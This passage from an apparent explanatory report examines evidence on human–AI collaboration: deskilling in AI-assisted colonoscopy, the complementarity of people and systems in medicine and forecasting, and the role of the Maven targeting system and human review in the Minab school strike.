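The rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

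Randomisation made the software-on and software-off days comparable, but not the periods before and after. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Doctors with more patients may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

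The result with the software on has more than one possible explanation. The doctors may have lost skill, with the software making up for about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also have lowered the detection rate both with and without the software. In a reply published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

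A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

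| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate after its removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the loss may come from a habit of looking less carefully that disappears once doctors stop using the software entirely.

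The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. For the seven inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

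Other studies suggest that doctors can keep or even gain skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors, in which those with already high detection rates kept improving at examinations without the software, while the others showed no significant change. Here too, three years of practice may explain the improvement. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with such software later did better in independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

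### Whether planners learn from a system's plans

If a system makes good plans, its users might learn to plan better by studying them. *Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (Van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes a test of this idea with 150 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students played a game in which they ordered parts, assembled phones and game computers, and shipped phones from the Netherlands to Germany before they knew the demand. Each student played three games of ten rounds and earned more money for scoring more points. In some games, they could see and apply a complete plan from a neural network that had outperformed about 50 people facing the same demand.

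When the AI's plan was available, students carried it out unchanged in about half of the rounds. Slides by Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan, *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, report that students departed from 16.2% of its individual recommendations in the second game and 12.4% in the third. Students also followed the plan more closely in later rounds within each game. Following the plan was usually wise, since students who departed further from it tended to score lower.

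To test for learning, the researchers compared students who had the system only in the second game with students who never had it. Both groups played the first and third games unaided. Average scores rose between those games by 2.5 points for students who had used the system and 2.9 points for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system's users were also no more likely to adopt two effective but less obvious strategies: buying more finished products towards the end, and allowing for the delay in getting electronic parts.

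The system helped some beginners while they had it. Students who had it in both the second and third games averaged 26.2 points in the second game, compared with 24.8 for those who never had it. But students who had it only in the second game did not score significantly more than the unaided group. By the third game, the unaided students had caught up through practice alone, averaging 25.5 points compared with 25.6 for those with the system.

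A plan shows what to do but not why, which may be one reason the students learned so little from it. Ten rounds may also have been too few for them to learn from the system or to lose skill by depending on it.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that depending on a system can reduce users' autonomy, even if it improves their decisions. Autonomy is the ability to make decisions and act on values that are one's own. It requires competence, meaning the mental abilities needed to decide well, and authenticity, meaning that a person's values don't come from distortion or illegitimate influence. Someone can lose autonomy in one area and keep it in others, so a doctor might become less autonomous in diagnosis but not in the rest of life.

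Using a tool well includes knowing when to stop trusting it. A radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan and knows this will spoil the image. AI systems usually give no such warning. Buijsman and colleagues argue that, over time, users may also lose the knowledge they need to decide without the system and lose confidence in their own judgement. They cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI. In another study, auditors who had mostly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Users who have lost this knowledge and confidence may fail to overrule the system when they should.

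Buijsman and colleagues also argue that a system can change users' values without their noticing. For example, after years of following software that treats a missed cancer as twenty times as bad as a needless biopsy, a doctor might come to feel this is the right balance without having thought about it. Glickman and Sharot's finding that people often don't notice an algorithm's influence makes this plausible, though their participants were judging moving dots rather than forming values.

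People can often give up skills without much harm. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, and Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided may be no worse off, provided they produce better code with AI than they once did alone. They consider it much more serious to lose control over one's values or the ability to make decisions. Van de Sande and colleagues, who include Buijsman, similarly argue that doctors who leave some of the watching to software during a colonoscopy can pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or misleading.

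Whether the software's benefit outweighs the loss of skill depends partly on how often doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If using it also lowered the unaided rate by 6 points, a hospital's overall detection rate would rise only if doctors used the software in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same loss of skill may have affected the unaided examinations in those trials. If it lowered their detection rate by 6 points too, the true gain from the software would be only 2.1 points, and the threshold would rise to about 74%.

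This calculation leaves out the skill needed to catch the software's mistakes. People who are bad at arithmetic can notice an absurd answer on a calculator if they know roughly what to expect, and a programmer can test code by running it. But checking a suggested diagnosis can take the same skill as making one. The case for preserving a skill is therefore strongest when users are supposed to catch the system's errors and cannot find them without that skill.

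It is harder to say when a change in values matters. Doctors also absorb values from teachers, colleagues and guidelines, and that alone doesn't make those values less their own. One possible test is whether the doctor would still accept the twenty-to-one ratio after learning that it came from the software and thinking it over.

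## When a person and a system together do better than either alone

How important it is for users to keep their skills depends partly on what they add to the system. A person and a system are complementary when they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a radiologist makes the right decision on 80% of difficult scans alone and on 85% with software. The software has helped the radiologist, but if it would be right on 90% by itself, the two are not complementary.

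In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" to mean that a person and a system together do better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy", or complementarity, to mean that they do better than either alone. A hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor, for legal or safety reasons, mainly needs to know whether the software helps the doctor. A company that could automate the decision also needs to compare the pair with the system alone, because the people it employs may be making the results worse.

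### How accurate a system has to be

If p is the share of cases in which the system's advice is right, then:

joint accuracy = p × accuracy when the advice is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when the advice is wrong

Suppose a person reading scans is right 70% of the time alone, 90% of the time with right advice from a system and 40% of the time with wrong advice. If the system is right with probability p, the person's accuracy with the advice is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.5p. The advice therefore raises the person's accuracy above 70% only if the system is right more than 60% of the time.

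The pair does better than the system alone if 0.4 + 0.5p is greater than p, so p must be below 0.8. This reader and system therefore do better together than either does alone only when the system is right between 60% and 80% of the time.

| System alone | Reader alone | Together | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 65% | Reader alone |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | Together |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | System alone or together |
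| 90% | 70% | 85% | System alone |

In the last row, for every 100 cases, the reader corrects 4 of the system's 10 errors but also changes 9 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones. The reader still does much better with the system than without it, so a study that compares only aided and unaided readers would count this as a success.

The example assumes that the reader would do equally well alone on the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In the Swedish ear-infection experiment, participants did much worse alone on the photographs that later came with wrong advice. Right advice raised their accuracy by as much as wrong advice lowered it, so that system only had to be right more than half the time to help them.

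Overall accuracy can also mislead when a condition is rare. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, software that never flags anyone is right 99.2% of the time. For screening, one should apply the formula separately to patients with and without the disease.

### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure called Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

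| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open-ended work) | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between this gain and the loss for decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often has routine parts that an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say.

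One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100 and people using it were wrong about only 10, they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain the results.

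A later synthesis covers generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. They plan to update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduces this loss to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

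The benefit over unaided people may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits. The automated process could also have introduced mistakes, although an AI from another company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors. Studies that divided the task between the person and the AI had better results on both comparisons, and studies that included explanations showed larger gains over unaided people. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of either dividing the task or providing explanations. The researchers treat the new patterns as ideas for experiments, since studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

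*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured the performance of the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. The assisted person did best in 16 of them.

McLaughlin and Spiess also show that the most accurate algorithm isn't necessarily the most useful, since it may be accurate mainly where the user would have been right anyway. In their online experiment, each participant made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task with a randomly assigned algorithm. The most helpful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than unaided participants or any of the algorithms alone. To build such a system, designers need data on where users go wrong as well as on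 the right answers.

### How much human involvement a forecast needs

Revilla and colleagues tested three levels of human involvement at a consumer-goods company that supplies a large online retailer in China. A machine-learning system forecast demand in six steps, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,888 products to one level for 50 weeks. Under automation, nobody could change the forecast. Under adjustable automation, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps, such as when the system weighed the company's own forecast against the retailer's. Under augmentation, they could intervene in all six. (The word here refers to the amount of human involvement, whether or not it helps.)

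The table shows the average error relative to actual demand, so lower numbers are better.

| Forecast | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

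Fully involving forecasters halved the error of long-term forecasts for established products but more than doubled the error for products launched within the last six months. For short-term forecasts of established products, letting forecasters intervene in only two steps worked best. The researchers suggest that a long sales history helps experienced forecasters recognise when something unusual is happening, while with little history they mistake random variation for a pattern.

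The figures come from a single week in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand may have been unusual. Oddly, the automated long-term forecasts were also worse for established products than for new ones, which should be harder to predict. The augmentation group had only 269 products, about a quarter of them presumably new, so a few very bad forecasts could have strongly affected the results for new products.

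The experiment had no group in which people forecast without the system, so it shows only that forecasters could improve on the system for some products. Complementarity also requires that people do better with the system than without it. The forecasters did poorly with new products, whereas the car-parts merchants increased profit on products with growing sales.

### Trials in clinics

MASAI, the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

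Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced readings by 44%. The extra detections would be less impressive if radiologists with AI had missed more of the dangerous cancers, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

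| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer.

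MASAI gives good evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it while doing less work. It didn't test the software alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than either alone. A larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

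Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested advice from a language model. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. One of the studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff later called the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

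Reviewers who see only the notes may mistake better record-keeping for better care. A later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore used treatment failure within 14 days as its main outcome. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool.

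The trial was probably too small to detect a realistic benefit. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that clinicians without the tool made some treatment error in more than half of visits, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial, so most of these errors must have done no harm that showed within two weeks. Even if every failure came from such an error, 13% fewer errors would reduce the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With this many patients, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is at least 0.6 percentage points.

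Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that, without the tool, a child who turned out to need specialist treatment would have gone home. Both studies used GPT-4o, and a more capable model might do better.

### Why planted errors and clinical trials can give opposite results

Some experiments find that advice makes people much less accurate, while trials of deployed tools usually find a benefit or no clear effect. Both findings can be correct, because researchers who plant errors choose how often the advice is wrong. Responding to advice in the same way in both settings, the reader in the earlier example would be right 65% of the time in an experiment where half of the advice was wrong, which is worse than without advice, but 87.5% of the time in a clinic where the system was wrong in 5% of cases, which is better than without it.

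The mammography experiment with planted errors gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the main set of images. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used only images that the software had read correctly. In that study, 231 emergency physicians in Turkey read 20 chest X-rays, first without and then with the software's marks. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung. With the marks, the share of subtle cases that physicians caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%.

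This figure could not have fallen, because the researchers counted a case as caught if the physician had recognised it at first or ordered a CT scan after seeing the marks. The study therefore measures how often correct advice helps physicians catch a diagnosis they had missed, but not the overall effect of using the software in a hospital.

A trial measures the overall effect, but the average can hide harm. In 1,000 cases with a system that is right 95% of the time, the reader in the example makes 190 more correct decisions because of right advice and 15 fewer because of wrong advice. The trial would show a large improvement, and the 15 patients would be hard to find in the data.

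The result also applies only where the system is about as accurate as it was in the trial. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already used in hospitals, that did little better than guessing in an independent test. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hospitals therefore need to check a tool's accuracy on their own patients before adopting it. Experiments with planted errors can then help predict what will happen if that accuracy is low.

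A trial also tests a whole way of working. MASAI changed both the number of radiologists who read each mammogram and what they saw, so its results don't show how well individual radiologists judged the AI's advice.

### What human review adds as systems improve

As a system improves, it gets harder for a human reviewer to correct more of its answers than they spoil. If the system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors corrects 20 answers in every 1,000. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 20 of the 950 right answers, or about 1 in 47. If the system is right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches the same share of errors, the limit is about 1 in 250. Reviewers may learn to interfere less with a better system, but if they approve everything, the review takes time without improving accuracy.

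Ordinary human review may already no longer improve the results of some systems. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, though, so the model did not have to question or examine a patient.

A system can also improve without adding much to what it and its user achieve together. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of mammography software on past screening results. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This halved the share of these cancers without a top score, where a radiologist's own reading matters most. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the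 share given the top score stayed at about 45%. A radiologist would still have to decide whether to recall each woman with a top score.

Human review stays useful longest where more data won't correct the system's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) model a manager who limits an algorithm's decisions with a simple rule. If a pricing algorithm recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol and the station around the corner charges $4.80, the manager might cap the price at $5.00. They show that such a limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. The limit can still help if the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge, such as competitors' prices, if it assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or if its data contain errors.

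The dairy in the earlier example could have this last problem, because its sales records leave out orders it couldn't fill. If the dairy runs out of yoghurt every week, a longer sales record only makes the system more confident in a forecast that is too low. A planner who has seen the empty shelves can correct the forecast by setting a minimum.

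## Targeting support in military operations

Armed forces, like the dairy, need people who can correct errors in a system's data. But officers often can't find out who was inside a building they attacked, and an uncorrected error can kill civilians. The US military's main targeting-support system is the Maven Smart System, which it used on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

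The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google designed the early software to help analysts make sense of huge amounts of video, according to Defense One (2026). Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 now.

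### From intelligence to a proposed strike

Maven first brings intelligence together on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes compared printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led the project, has said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

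Image-recognition models search video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A human analyst confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank priorities.

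According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS describes dramatic improvement since then but gives no newer accuracy figures.

Fixed targets usually go through a different process. Former military leaders told Albergotti that CENTCOM keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, that military lawyers can scrutinize. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target. If they notice something odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The commander then decides whether to strike.

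If Maven labels a lorry as a missile launcher, an analyst reviewing the label can look at the picture and see the mistake. But if an old record lists a school as a barracks, a picture of the roof may look just as the analyst expects. To find that mistake, the analyst has to doubt the record and look for evidence elsewhere.

### What the language models do

At the start of the Iran war, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir's software lets users ask questions in ordinary language and analyse documents they upload. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of objects that image-recognition models have detected.

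Language models have increased the number of targets the system can handle from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to Manson's reporting, summarised by GZERO Media (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Claude chose targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising relevant documents. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as suggesting a target, since a model that summarises files for a target-ranking system can affect the ranking without naming any target.

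A model's summaries can matter a great deal even if the model never proposes a strike. If a file contains one analyst's doubt about a building and the summary leaves it out, a reviewer who reads only the summary will not know about the doubt.

### How volume limits review

In an invented example, ten officers work for twelve hours to review 1,000 proposed targets. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per target. With 5,000 targets, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

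Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. A thorough check, with recent imagery and a search for signs of civilian use, takes 45 minutes per target and catches 90% of errors. The officers have time to check 160 targets this way. If they choose the 160 at random, they will catch about three of the 20 errors on average, and all 1,000 targets will still have gone through human review.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month. Published sources don't give the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time officers have for review is "exceedingly small" and that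 mistakes will follow.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Much of the saving in staff may come from automating tasks that don't need a person, such as copying data between systems. But if 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each has a hundred times as many to judge. CSIS gives no error rates for either group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two groups judged targets equally well.

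Officers also have more time to check a fixed target, such as a naval base, than a mobile missile launcher that may drive away within the hour. In the invented example, the ten officers could give all 1,000 targets a 45-minute check in about two weeks, working 75 hours each. For buildings on a list that the military has kept for years, a shortage of time on the day of the attack results partly from earlier decisions about when to check the list and how many targets to strike at once.

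### The dispute over Lavender

The shortest review times in public reports are for Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers treated its output almost as if it were a human decision. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army had approved the system's use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that it was right about 90% of the time.

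Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in under 21 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these mistakes if the people wrongly listed were men.

The Israeli military rejects this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

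Both sides agree that a tool with this name combines information about suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it rates people and how much officers relied on it. The military's reply mostly describes what analysts are required to do, while the officers describe what they say happened, so evidence of the rules can't settle the disagreement. The accounts of six anonymous officers also can't show how every unit worked. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence, but neither side has published them.

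### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning classes. The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 1 July 2026) describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

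Sources disagree about the number of dead. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who put it at 175 or more, most of them children. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The last two counts are the most detailed, and they nearly agree.

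The school building had once belonged to the military base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. The school also had an online presence for years, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

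The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the sports field were already there, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake. Someone would also have had to look at it without asking whether the label was still right.

The New York Times reported the first official findings on 11 March. A preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at CENTCOM had created the coordinates from the outdated data, and officials could not yet say why nobody had double-checked it. The same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a Washington Post report, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), that the school building itself had been on the list.

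A week later, on 18 March, Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were to blame. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign said that analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to enter this information in the database. In April, Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) grouped the strike with earlier American ones, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. That attack happened two years before Project Maven began, which shows that the military could make such mistakes without it.

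In July, Cohen's sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and had approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

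Bloomberg gave a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's account. The review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Staff using Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

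Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

The UN mission reported the same month that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that US forces had targeted the school building intentionally, and rejected the idea that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. This is compatible with the reports about old data, because officers could have aimed at the building while wrongly believing it was military. The mission nonetheless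 said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The US State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

In October, Crust News relayed another Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's own inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon still had not published it when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

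### How far Maven was to blame

The March and September reports could both be right. Albergotti's sources explained how the wrong label got into the database, and no one has suggested that Maven put it there. Bloomberg's sources explained why the people preparing the strike didn't catch it. Human analysts could have caused the error, and other staff could then have missed it because they relied too much on Maven.

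If staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, they made an error of omission, like a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software marked nothing. How much the absence of a warning should have reassured them depends on what Maven checked. Suppose 2% of records are wrong because they are out of date, and a system flags 80% of these and 10% of the correct ones. The chance that an unflagged record is wrong is then about 0.45%. If the system never checks for old data, the chance remains 2%, however reliable the system is at other tasks.

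CNN's report doesn't fit easily with this explanation. Commanders who bypassed a warning knew, or could have known, that the intelligence was old. They may have thought the risk acceptable, or seen so many warnings that they no longer took them seriously. In either case, they would have chosen to accept old data, and better alerts might not have changed that. Both accounts could be true if the commanders saw warnings in one system while more junior staff waited for an alert in another. The published reports don't make clear who saw which screens.

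Maven may also have contributed by making the pace of the attack possible. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the US military could once have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. At that pace, staff might have had longer to examine the Minab site, or commanders might have left it for later. Maven could have contributed in this way without malfunctioning, and commanders could have used the time it saved to check targets more thoroughly.

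Officials used the word "over-reliance" to describe a document the public has not seen. Until the Pentagon releases it, outsiders can't tell whether investigators established what staff believed about Maven or inferred it from how quickly the staff worked. The Pentagon and its contractors also have an interest in where the blame falls. Officials may find it convenient to blame the software, and Palantir has an obvious reason to blame the data.

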